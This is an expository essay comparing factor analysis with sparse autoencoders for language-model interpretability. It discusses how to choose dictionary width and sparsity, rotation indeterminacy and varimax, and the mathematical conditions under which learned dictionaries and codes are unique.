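# Choosing the Width and Sparsity of Sparse Autoencoders: Lessons from Factor Analysis

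## What do factor analysis and sparse autoencoders have in common?

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining the correlations among many measured variables by a smaller number of unmeasured ones, called factors. Psychologists developed much of it in the first half of the twentieth century to study mental tests. For example, people who do well at vocabulary tend to do well at reading comprehension, and factor analysis attributes this to a common factor, such as verbal ability. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much newer tool, from research on artificial neural networks. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and most of these numbers mean little to a human reader individually. An SAE is a second, simpler network trained to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

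Both methods represent an observed vector as a weighted sum of hidden components, and both require the analyst to choose the number of components. Psychometricians have argued since the 1930s about how to make that choice and whether the same components reappear in a new sample. SAE researchers now face similar questions, but the two models match only partially, which limits how much they can learn from the older debate.

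### The common factor model

Suppose that a psychologist gives six tests to a few hundred people. Three are verbal (vocabulary, reading comprehension, sentence completion) and three reward speed (addition, counting dots, copying symbols). Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, write the common factor model for such data as

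x = Λξ + δ

The vector x holds one person's six test scores, measured as departures from the average. The vector ξ (xi) holds that person's factor scores, one for verbal ability and one for speed. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with a row for each test and a column for each factor. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability and zero on speed, then someone one standard deviation above average in verbal ability should score 0.8 standard deviations above average on vocabulary. The last term, δ (delta), is the part of each score that the factors do not account for, which includes luck on the day and any skill that only that test requires. The model assumes that these unique parts are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another.

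Nobody observes ξ, so the analyst works from the covariances among the tests. For these the model implies

Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ

where Σ (sigma) is the six-by-six matrix of variances and covariances among the tests, Φ (phi) is the same thing for the two factors, and the prime marks a transposed matrix. Ψ (psi) holds the variances of the unique parts on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With everything in standard units the arithmetic is short. If vocabulary and reading comprehension have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on verbal ability alone, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the two factors correlate at 0.3 and addition loads 0.7 on speed, vocabulary and addition should correlate at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.17. Vocabulary's own variance of 1 splits into 0.64 that the factor explains and 0.36 that is unique to the test.

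The analyst fits the model by looking for values of Λ, Φ and Ψ whose implied Σ is close to the sample covariances. As Preacher and colleagues note, the data do not determine the loadings uniquely, so the analyst picks the solution that is easiest to interpret. This is usually the one closest to the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone's simple structure, in which each test loads on few factors and each factor on few tests.

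*An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes data that Holzinger and Swineford published in 1939 from a real, somewhat larger battery. In that data set, 301 people took 24 psychological tests, and four factors account for 46% of the variance in their scores.

### The sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it holds one activation vector per token. In Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, that vector has 4,096 entries. An SAE for one layer consists of an encoder and a decoder:

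z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies an activation function σ that sets most entries to zero. (This σ is unrelated to the covariance matrix Σ.) The result is z, a list of M numbers, one per latent. The decoder multiplies each column of D by its latent's entry in z, then adds up the results and a constant vector c to get the reconstruction x̂. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations. Together the columns form the dictionary, and M is its width. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small across many tokens, while another mechanism keeps z sparse. L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in z.

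*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a public collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, uses the word "latent" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that the language model is supposed to represent. A latent is a column that training produced, and whether it matches a feature is an open question in each case.

The usual reason for using more latents than the activation vector has entries is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so any extra features must overlap with others and interfere with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks that training can still produce superposition if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Interference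 does harm only when overlapping features appear in the same input, which rarely happens when features are sparse.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), are stored in a single number h, the first minus the second. Reading a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently on 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the method recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear reading of h recovers only half of it, however rare the features are. So the nonlinear step in the encoder is essential. The same survey fits three features into a plane by setting their directions 120 degrees apart. Any one of them alone can be recovered exactly,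 but all three at equal strength sum to zero, the same result as when none is present.

If a layer does store its features this way, a method that yields at most one component per dimension cannot give each feature its own component. Shi and colleagues list factor analysis among the methods with this limit, and they give the limit as their reason for using an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than dimensions. The evidence that layers store features this way is weaker than the use of overcomplete dictionaries suggests, because nobody has an independent list of the features in a real language model to count and compare with its number of dimensions.

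Current SAEs are nonetheless wide. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for the Qwen family of language models, the width is 16 times the size of the activation vector for most models and 64 times for the widest SAEs, with 50 or 100 latents active per token. These widths are design choices and don't measure how many features a model has. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the predecessor of the Gemma 3 collection, offered more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, but cautioned that many of these latents probably overlap.

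### How the activation function sets L0

Early SAEs for language models used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and added to the loss a coefficient λ times the sum of the entries in z (the L1 norm). A larger λ gives a sparser code, but the trainer learns the L0 only after training, and has to try several values of λ to reach a particular L0. Because the penalty depends on the size of each activation as well as the number of them, it also shrinks activations that the reconstruction needs. Trainers hold every decoder column at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns long to compensate.

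Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with TopK, a function that keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. The trainer therefore sets L0 directly by choosing k. The drawback is that a token that carries almost no information gets as many latents as one that carries a great deal.

Unlike TopK, BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the entries from a whole batch of tokens and keep the largest. With batches of 4,096 tokens and k = 32, they keep the top 131,072 entries, so L0 averages 32. Some tokens had a single active latent and others more than 80. At the same average L0, reconstruction error was lower than with TopK on both language models in the study, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. After training,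 a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. Otherwise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the code for one input would depend on which other inputs were in its batch.

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, motivate the threshold with a case like this. Suppose the encoder's value for a latent, before the activation function, is about 5 when the matching feature is present and at most 1 when it is absent. ReLU lets the small positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias by 1 removes them but also reduces the 5 to 4. A JumpReLU with its threshold at 1 outputs zero for the small values and leaves the 5 unchanged.

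The penalty here is λ times the number of active latents, whatever their size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive a gradient for the threshold that is zero when an activation right at the threshold reduces the squared error by about λ on average. So λ is roughly how much an activation must reduce the squared error to be worth keeping. The L0 that a given λ produces depends on the language model. To get JumpReLU SAEs to an L0 near 16, Bussmann and colleagues needed a λ of 0.004 on GPT-2 Small and 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B. McDougall and colleagues avoid most of the search for λ by penalizing the squared distance between the number of active latents and a chosen target, which ranges from 10 to 150 for their single-layer SAEs.

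In all four designs, L0 therefore depends on a number someone chose. With TopK and BatchTopK that number is L0 itself, and with the designs that use a penalty it is the penalty's weight or a target L0.

### Where the parts correspond

The parts of the two models correspond fairly well. The table compares the Holzinger–Swineford battery with a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3.5-9B from *Beyond Token Scale* (2026).

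| Part of the model | Factor analysis of 24 tests | SAE on Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed vector | One person's 24 test scores | One token's 4,096 activations |
| Sample | 301 people | 1 billion tokens |
| Number of components | 4 factors | 65,536 latents (the width) |
| Component's pattern in the data | A column of loadings | A decoder direction |
| Amount of each component in one case | Factor scores | Latent activations, 128 of them nonzero on average |
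| Left over | Unique parts, δ | Residual, x − x̂ |

Psychometricians compare two columns of loadings with the same formula that SAE researchers use to compare two decoder directions. Psychometricians call it Tucker's congruence coefficient, and SAE researchers call it cosine similarity. In machine learning, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) also treat SAEs as a statistical procedure. Their paper, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, analyzes SAEs as estimators for dictionary learning rather than assuming that latents are meaningful. Dictionary learning is the older problem of finding directions whose sparse combinations reconstruct a set of signals.

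The table has no row for the encoder. A factor analyst can estimate the loadings from the covariances and compute people's scores later or not at all. An SAE learns its dictionary together with the encoder that computes its scores, and the encoder has to be one matrix multiplication followed by σ.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is in the number of components relative to the number of variables. Factor analysis compresses, for example from 24 tests to four factors, while a sparse autoencoder expands, for example from 4,096 activations to 65,536 latents. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues define their model with no more factors than variables, and in their five data sets they keep two to five factors for 10 to 26 variables. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) also introduces factor analysis with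 far fewer factors than variables.

A factor model can fail because it has only a few factors. Two factors cannot reproduce every possible pattern of correlations among six tests, so we learn something about the tests when two factors fit well. Six factors could reproduce any pattern, with no unique variance left over, so we would learn nothing from a good fit. An SAE has this problem from the outset. Without a limit on L0, a dictionary of 8,192 directions (each of the 4,096 axes and its opposite) would reconstruct every activation vector perfectly without explaining any of them. Sparsity therefore has to make failure possible in an SAE, as the small number of factors does in factor analysis. A psychometric argument about the number of factors may then apply to L0 as much as to width.

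Factor analysis and sparse autoencoders both favor sparsity, but in different places. In factor analysis, simple structure requires zeros in the loadings. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues turn Thurstone's rules into numerical checks: a loading of 0.10 or less is negligible, one of 0.40 or more is salient, and every test should have a negligible loading on at least one factor. The factor scores don't need to be sparse. Everyone has some level of verbal ability, for example, and Moran and Aragam treat the bell curve as the standard case for how such scores vary. In an SAE, whereas nearly all of a token's scores are zero, a decoder direction may have nonzero entries in all 4,096 positions, and no part of the training objective discourages those nonzero entries.

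In factor analysis, if the data table has one row per person, the common part is a table of scores times a table of loadings. Transposing the data table swaps the roles of the scores and loadings. Sparsity in an SAE is therefore something like simple structure among tokens instead of among variables, since each token should involve few latents. But Thurstone's reasons for wanting simple structure were about tests, and the similar algebra alone doesn't show that they apply to SAEs.

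Factor scores can also be negative, and a verbal ability score well below average is as informative as one well above. Under ReLU and TopK, the entries of z are zero or positive, so an SAE needs separate latents for the two ends of a scale. Nelson and colleagues cite findings that trained dictionaries often contain both a direction and its near opposite. A single bipolar factor would therefore correspond to two latents in the SAE's width.

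Factor analysis and SAEs treat unexplained variance differently. In the Holzinger–Swineford data, the four factors leave 54% of the variance unexplained. This need not be a failure, because the factors are meant to explain only the variance that the tests share, and the model has a separate term, Ψ, for the variance unique to each test. An SAE has no such term. Its loss weights error in every entry of the vector equally, so the loss falls when latents capture variation unique to a single entry. In this respect, the SAE's closest classical relative is probabilistic principal component analysis, which Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues describe as the special case of the factor model with uncorrelated factors and the same noise variance for every variable.

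The SAE's user can't treat the residual as measurement error either. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations. Its predictions fell to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so they must have depended on much of what the reconstructions left out.

Sample sizes in factor analysis and SAE training differ so much that different worries are reasonable for each. The five data sets of Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues have between 178 and 2,794 cases. For SAEs, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes 500 million tokens as its full training budget, *Gemma Scope* used 4 to 16 billion per SAE, and Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for their largest. With 301 people, much of any disagreement between two factor analyses may be due to which people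 were sampled. In the SAE of the table, the average latent is active on about two million training tokens, so if two such SAEs disagree about a typical latent, a shortage of data is not the first cause to suspect.

That average should be discounted somewhat, because tokens from one passage are much less independent than people taking a test, and because latents differ enormously in how often they are active. Some latents are never active. This problem has no close parallel in factor analysis, where every person has a score on every factor. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra training term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the residual. Other researchers reinitialize dead latents from time to time during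 training.

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how wide to make the dictionary, how many latents may be active at once, and whether to revive dead latents or take them as a sign that the dictionary is too wide.

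## Does requiring sparsity make the solution unique?

Even after an analyst has settled the number of components, many different sets of components may fit the data equally well. In factor analysis, the loadings can change without affecting the fit, and a person's factor scores can change even when the loadings stay the same. Requiring sparsity is the usual remedy for the first problem, in both SAEs and factor analysis. Theorists can state exactly the conditions under which it works, but these are hard to check for a large SAE. Sparsity does less for the second problem.

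### Rotating the factors

Take four tests and two uncorrelated factors. Vocabulary and reading comprehension have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the first factor and zero on the second. Addition and counting dots have loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 on the second factor and zero on the first. With uncorrelated factors, the model for the covariances reduces to Σ = ΛΛ′ + Ψ. Now multiply Λ by an orthogonal matrix Q, which turns the axes without stretching them, so that QQ′ is the identity matrix. Then

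(ΛQ)(ΛQ)′ = ΛQQ′Λ′ = ΛΛ′

and the implied covariances are the same as before. A turn of 45 degrees gives the loadings on the right of this table.

| Test | Verbal | Speed | General | Speed minus verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Addition | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Counting dots | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Vocabulary and reading comprehension still correlate at 0.57 × 0.49 + 0.57 × 0.49, or 0.56. Vocabulary and addition still don't correlate, because their two products cancel. But the psychological interpretation changes from two separate abilities (left) to one general ability plus a factor that separates fast people from verbal ones (right). Each person's factor scores rotate with the axes, so the predicted test scores don't change either, and we couldn't tell which interpretation is right from any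 amount of data on these four tests.

The problem disappears if the analyst knows in advance which loadings are zero. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, which psychometricians call confirmatory factor analysis. Suppose that a third verbal test, sentence completion, has a loading of 0.6 on the verbal factor alone. The three verbal tests then correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and the analyst can calculate vocabulary's loading, except for its sign, as √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. The third test is necessary because with two tests per factor the data determine only the product of the loadings, 0.56, which fits loadings of 0.7 and 0.8 as well as 0.8 and 0.7.

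Known zeros don't always make the solution unique. As Sturma and colleagues recall, Wilson and Worcester noticed in 1939 that a model with six tests and three factors generally has two different solutions, even after the analyst fixes enough zeros to stop rotation. In exploratory work, the analyst doesn't know where the zeros are and has to look for a rotation that produces them.

### Simple structure and varimax

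Thurstone proposed simple structure as a way to choose among rotations. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes the five rules he gave in 1947. Every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and every factor should have at least as many tests with zero loadings as there are factors. The other three rules concern pairs of factors: several tests should load on one and not the other, few should load on both, and, when there are four or more factors, a large share should load on neither. In a plot of the loadings on two such factors, the points lie near the origin or in two streaks along the axes.

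Thurstone thought these rules were probably enough to make the solution unique, and he asked for a proof. He also complained that the idea had met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians." They objected that all rotations fit equally well, so preferring one could only be a matter of taste.

Thurstone rotated by hand and judged the plots by eye. In 1958 the psychologist Henry Kaiser replaced the judgment with a formula, varimax, which is still the most popular method. If aᵢⱼ is the entry for row i and column j after rotation, and there are n rows and m columns, varimax chooses the rotation that maximizes

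V = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ² )² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared entries in one column. It is large when a column has a few big entries and many near zero, and small when all the entries are moderate. For the four tests, V is 0.107 with the verbal and speed factors and 0.011 after the 45-degree turn. No other angle gives a larger V than the verbal and speed factors, so varimax would choose them.

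Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, which is often implausible, since people with high verbal ability also tend to be fast. Oblique rotation drops this requirement by allowing any invertible matrix T in place of Q, and compensates by changing the covariances among the factors from Φ to T⁻¹Φ(T⁻¹)′. This leaves more freedom for the sparsity requirement to remove. With four factors, an orthogonal rotation has six free angles, and an oblique rotation has 12 free numbers. Oblique rotation is also more like an SAE, whose decoder directions need not be perpendicular and whose latents often occur together.

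### When a sparse rotation is the right one

The statisticians' objection is correct for factors whose scores follow a bell curve. If two such scores are independent, a plot of one against the other is a round cloud that looks the same however the axes are rotated. James Clerk Maxwell's theorem establishes that, among independent variables, only those with a bell curve have a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged. If the scores are independent and have any other distribution, the data contain information about which axes are right. Rohe and Zeng use this to argue that varimax can make a table easier to read and, under certain conditions, also estimate the true factors.

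Their main condition concerns kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. The bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A leptokurtic variable has a higher one, which roughly means that extreme values are more common. Mixing independent variables pulls the kurtosis back toward 3. If they all have variance 1 and kurtosis κ, a mixture with weights aⱼ, whose squares add up to one, has kurtosis

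3 + (κ − 3) Σⱼ aⱼ⁴

A single unmixed factor has Σⱼ aⱼ⁴ = 1. An equal mixture of two has Σⱼ aⱼ⁴ = 1/2, so mixing halves the amount by which kurtosis exceeds 3. Varimax maximizes fourth powers, so it finds the unmixed factors when κ is above 3. When κ is exactly 3, every rotation scores the same, and when κ is below 3, varimax would select the most thorough mixture.

Sparse variables are leptokurtic, meaning that their kurtosis is above 3. Rohe and Zeng prove this for any variable that has finite first four moments and is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always. The kurtosis is usually far above 3. For example, a feature that has strength 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. In the SAE on Qwen3.5-9B described earlier, 128 of 65,536 latents are active on an average token, so the average latent is zero 99.8% of the time.

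Thurstone argued for sparse loadings, and his argument may not apply to SAEs, where the scores are sparse. Rohe and Zeng apply varimax to both the table of loadings and the table of scores, and their theorem requires sparsity, or at least high kurtosis, in whichever table the analyst wants to recover. When that table is the scores, their defense of rotation fits an SAE at least as well as it fits a battery of mental tests, where the scores are not sparse. In their demonstration, they recorded which of 102,660 words occur in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and extracted eight principal components (the directions of greatest variance). Before rotation, the plots of article scores had streaks running at odd angles, and after varimax the streaks lay along the axes.

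The theorem's other conditions are more of a problem. The rows must be independent draws from one distribution, but tokens from the same passage are not independent. Each row's factor scores must also be independent of one another. Features of text surely violate this condition, since a feature for French and a feature for a particular French word will rarely be independent.

The sample must also be large enough. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that with m factors of fixed kurtosis, varimax fails to recover the rotation from fewer than about m² observations and succeeds with somewhat more. When the kurtosis is close to 3, the sample size they can prove sufficient is much larger. For a layer with 4,096 activations, even 4,096 factors would need only somewhat more than 17 million tokens, so a lack of data is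 not the obstacle for an SAE.

A layer with 4,096 activations has at most 4,096 principal components, and rotating them doesn't change their number, so rotation can't produce an SAE's 65,536 latents. A method that uses only the covariances can't produce them either, because 4,096 activations have about 8 million distinct variances and covariances, while the dictionary has 268 million entries. An SAE has to get its directions from more detailed information about which combinations of activations occur, so its uniqueness needs a separate argument.

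### What sparsity settles in an SAE

Suppose that an SAE has learned two perpendicular directions for two features that never occur together. Its code for a token (the list z) is then (1, 0) or (0, 1). Rotating both the directions and the codes by 45 degrees leaves the reconstruction exact, but the codes become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). L0 doubles, and one activation is negative, which ReLU and TopK rule out. Even with negative values allowed, the L1 norm would rise from 1 to 1.41. Sparsity therefore removes the free rotation of factor analysis, at least when features are rare enough that most tokens contain only a few.

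The order of the latents is still arbitrary, like the order of factors in factor analysis. This is harmless, but anyone comparing two SAEs must first match their latents. Scale and sign are usually fixed, because training keeps decoder columns at unit length and activations nonnegative.

Training can also stop at a solution that is not the best one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features, two latents, and at most one latent active at a time. The first latent responds to both features and writes the average of their directions, while the second is dead. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, and the gradient is zero, so training that reached this point would stay there unless something disturbed it. One latent per feature would reconstruct both perfectly. But while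 the second latent is dead, separating the features does not reduce the total error, which would still be 1 if the first latent captured one feature perfectly and ignored the other.

An SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly even when its latents are wrong. Tang and colleagues show that many solutions give zero error once the width exceeds the number of true features. In a synthetic case with four features, they trained an SAE to almost zero error although none of its learned directions lined up with a feature. Their analysis relies on the activation function for sparsity and adds no penalty, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat good reconstruction as evidence that the latents are correct. A strict limit on L0 would help. For example, if features appear one at a time and only one latent may be active, that latent can reconstruct the feature only if its learned direction matches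 the feature's. Tang and colleagues instead fix some of the learned directions at known values, which improved recovery of the true features. In factor analysis, this would be a step from exploratory toward confirmatory analysis.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that dictionary learning with an L1 penalty becomes convex, and so has no inferior local optima, when the width reaches N(N+1)/2 for N data points. For a billion tokens, that is 5 × 10¹⁷ latents, which is too many to be a useful summary of the data.

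Dorrell also asks which latents can be part of a local optimum, without assuming that the data come from any true set of features. Roughly, a latent can be if the other latents still reach the extremes of their ranges while it is off. Independent sparse features meet this condition whatever the angle between their directions, and so do some strongly correlated ones, so it is weaker than the independence that varimax needs. But an optimal latent can never be active only when another one is. For example, a language model might represent "text in base64" (a way of writing data as letters and digits) and, separately, "digits in base64." The second occurs only with the first, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both unchanged. The penalty may therefore make even a unique solution differ from the features that the network represents.

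### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Sparsity also fails to give a unique answer if the dictionary contains redundant directions. Put four in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two. It is also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Both codes are exact and both have two active latents, so a limit on L0 cannot choose between them. (An L1 penalty would, since the activations sum to 2 in one code and 1.49 in the other.)

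Long before SAEs, mathematicians studying sparse coding found several conditions that rule out such ties. The simplest uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Directions are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero, with weights that are not all zero. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that if a vector has an exact code with fewer active latents than half the spark, every other exact code for that vector has more active latents. This is because two different codes with k active latents each would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, which is impossible when 2k is less than the spark.

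In the plane above, any three directions are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single active latent. With 4,096-dimensional activations, the spark could be as high as 4,097, which would extend the guarantee to codes with 2,048 active latents. But a single pair of exactly opposite directions reduces the spark to 2, and then the theorem guarantees nothing. Such a pair is less of a problem than this suggests for an SAE with nonnegative activations, which doesn't need to use both directions at once. The classical conditions are sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so a dictionary that fails them may still give unique codes.

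Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so theorists often use mutual coherence instead. Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. Any s directions are linearly independent if μ(s − 1) < 1. A tie between two codes with k active latents each involves at most 2k directions, so such codes are unique if μ(2k − 1) < 1. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), which applies these ideas to SAEs, gives the weaker condition μ(k − 1) < 1. This condition doesn't guarantee uniqueness, because the four directions in the plane satisfy it for k = 2 and still allow a tie.

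An SAE of ordinary size cannot satisfy the coherence condition. With 128 active latents, μ would have to be below 1/255, or 0.004. The Welch bound limits how far apart M directions in n dimensions can be, requiring μ to be at least √((M − n)/(n(M − 1))). For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.015. Even the best possible dictionary of that shape would guarantee uniqueness only up to 33 active latents, and a trained dictionary, which has many similar directions, would guarantee it only up to far fewer.

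Coherence is so strict because it considers only the worst pair. The restricted isometry property considers whole groups of directions. It requires that, for some small number r,

(1 − r)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + r)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most a given number of active latents. In plain terms, any small group of directions must be nearly perpendicular, so that a reconstruction is about as long as its code. If this holds for codes with 2k active latents, two codes with k each cannot produce the same reconstruction. The difficulty is again in checking. A dictionary of 4,096 directions has more than 10⁹⁶ groups of 40.

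All of this assumes a known dictionary. When the dictionary also has to be learned, *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that suitable data can still determine it, up to the order and scale of its directions, if the dictionary's spark is more than twice the number of active components. If k directions are active at a time, the number of data points used in the proof is k times the square of the number of possible groups of k directions. That is 4,050 data points for ten directions with two active, and a number with almost 200 digits for 4,096 directions with 40 active. According to the paper, a large enough random sample typically gives uniqueness too, but SAE training could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible groups.

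*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) later proved that some or all of the directions can be recovered from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition, the analyst overestimates its size, or the data contain far fewer groups than the earlier proof used. The result for overestimated sizes matters for SAEs because nobody knows the right width. But the guarantee applies to the dictionary that gives the sparsest codes, which an SAE trained by gradient descent may not find.

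*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. According to Dorrell, this result also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can meet this condition, or 8,192 for a layer with 4,096 activations. The wide dictionaries in current use have far more directions than that.

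### Known loadings, unknown scores

Even if the psychologist knew the loadings exactly, the test scores would not determine the factor scores. In the four-test example, each person has four observed scores, but the model has six unobserved quantities per person (two factor scores and four unique parts), so there are too few observed scores to determine them all.

The usual response is to estimate each factor score by the best weighted sum of the tests. Call this estimate ξ̂, and let ρ be its correlation with the factor. If factor and tests have variance 1, the estimate accounts for ρ² of the factor's variance, and the remaining 1 − ρ² has nothing to do with the tests. A computer can supply the remainder from random numbers. Draw a random variable τ (tau) with variance 1 − ρ², unrelated to the tests, and define two sets of scores, ξ̂ + τ and ξ̂ − τ. With the unique parts adjusted to match,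 both sets satisfy every assumption of the model and both reproduce each person's test scores exactly. Their correlation is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

and no two valid sets can correlate less than this. At ρ = 0.9, which most researchers would be happy with, the figure is 0.62. At ρ = 0.71 it is zero, so two people could use the same data and the same loadings, follow all the rules, and produce scores that are unrelated.

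For a single factor uncorrelated with the others, ρ² is S/(1 + S), where S is the sum, over the factor's tests, of the squared loading divided by the unique variance. In the four-test example, ρ is 0.86 for the verbal factor and 0.69 for the speed factor. The correlation between two valid sets of scores can therefore be as low as 0.47 for the verbal factor and −0.05 for the speed factor.

*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces the history of the problem. In 1927 Charles Spearman, the founder of factor analysis, published *The Abilities of Man*, about the general intelligence factor he called g. Wilson pointed out in a review that many different constructed variables could serve as g. Piaggio then split g into a part that the tests determine and a part that they don't, and Guttman extended the analysis to several correlated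 factors and derived the minimum correlation above. Psychometricians paid little attention to the problem in the 1960s. Schönemann and Wang revived it in the 1970s, and a series of papers followed.

In the 1980s Bartholomew argued that there was no paradox. In his view, a factor score is a random quantity about which the tests give incomplete information, so analysts should report the uncertainty. Peeters agrees that they should report it but doesn't think this settles the matter, because the estimates still lack the properties that the model assigns to factor scores. A special journal issue in 1996 did not bring the two sides closer. I think Bartholomew's answer is adequate for a psychologist who only wants a score with a margin of error. It is less helpful to one who inspects the loadings, calls the factor "speed," and assumes that this name now identifies a single ranking of people.

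Both camps can agree that more tests would help. If every test has a loading of 0.5 on a single factor, three tests give a minimum correlation of zero, 27 give 0.8 and 297 give 0.98. Piaggio proved in the 1930s that the indeterminacy of g disappears as the number of tests grows without limit. Peeters extends this to any factor model with identified loadings, as long as the number of factors stays finite, every factor affects a fixed share of the variables, and its effects don't shrink toward zero. He concludes that factor analysis may suit data with thousands of variables better than the short questionnaires psychologists use it for.

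The thousands of variables in a language model's layer don't remove the problem for an SAE, because the proof assumes fewer than half as many factors as variables, and loadings in which no factor's column is a weighted sum of the others. An SAE with 65,536 latents on 4,096 activations violates both assumptions. At least 61,440 independent combinations of its decoder directions cancel out exactly, and adding the weights of any such combination to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged, even without noise. Larger layers don't help if the dictionary grows with them. When there are 16 times as many latents as activations, the number of independent combinations that cancel is always at least fifteen-sixteenths of the number of latents.

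The ambiguity in factor analysis therefore comes from the unique parts and shrinks as variables are added, whereas in an SAE it comes from the surplus of directions. Only sparsity, with some help from the ban on negative latent activations, can reduce the ambiguity in an SAE. The uncertainty is about which latents should be active on a token. If one knew which 128 they were, 4,096 activations would normally be more than enough to determine their values.

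### Known dictionary, unknown codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that fixing the dictionary does not always determine which latents activate. They construct a dictionary containing four directions in a plane, like those above, and show that for any continuous encoder, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. They conclude that SAEs can be unstable even when training returns the same dictionary every time.

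The theorem proves only that one such dictionary exists, and its directions all lie in a space of only k dimensions, which no one training an SAE would want. An SAE may also be unable to implement the alternative encoder, since its own encoder is a single matrix multiplication followed by σ. The theorem therefore shows that the same dictionary does not guarantee the same codes, but experiments are needed to find out how often the codes differ in practice.

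Nelson and colleagues' positive result replaces the restricted isometry property with a version that they can measure. For any two tokens in the data, the directions of the latents active on either token must be nearly perpendicular as a group. This avoids having to examine all 10⁹⁶ possible groups. If two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct well, and have sufficiently varied codes, then their dictionaries and codes agree, up to order and sign, within an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Codes are sufficiently varied if no two latents always occur together and the activations of each group fill out a region. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalized the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean and discovered that their original assumption about varied activations was too weak. They strengthened it, and the conclusion still holds.

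The guarantee is about whether SAEs agree with each other, and two SAEs could agree but both be wrong about the network's features. It also applies only to a particular distribution of data and in the limit of perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't approach.

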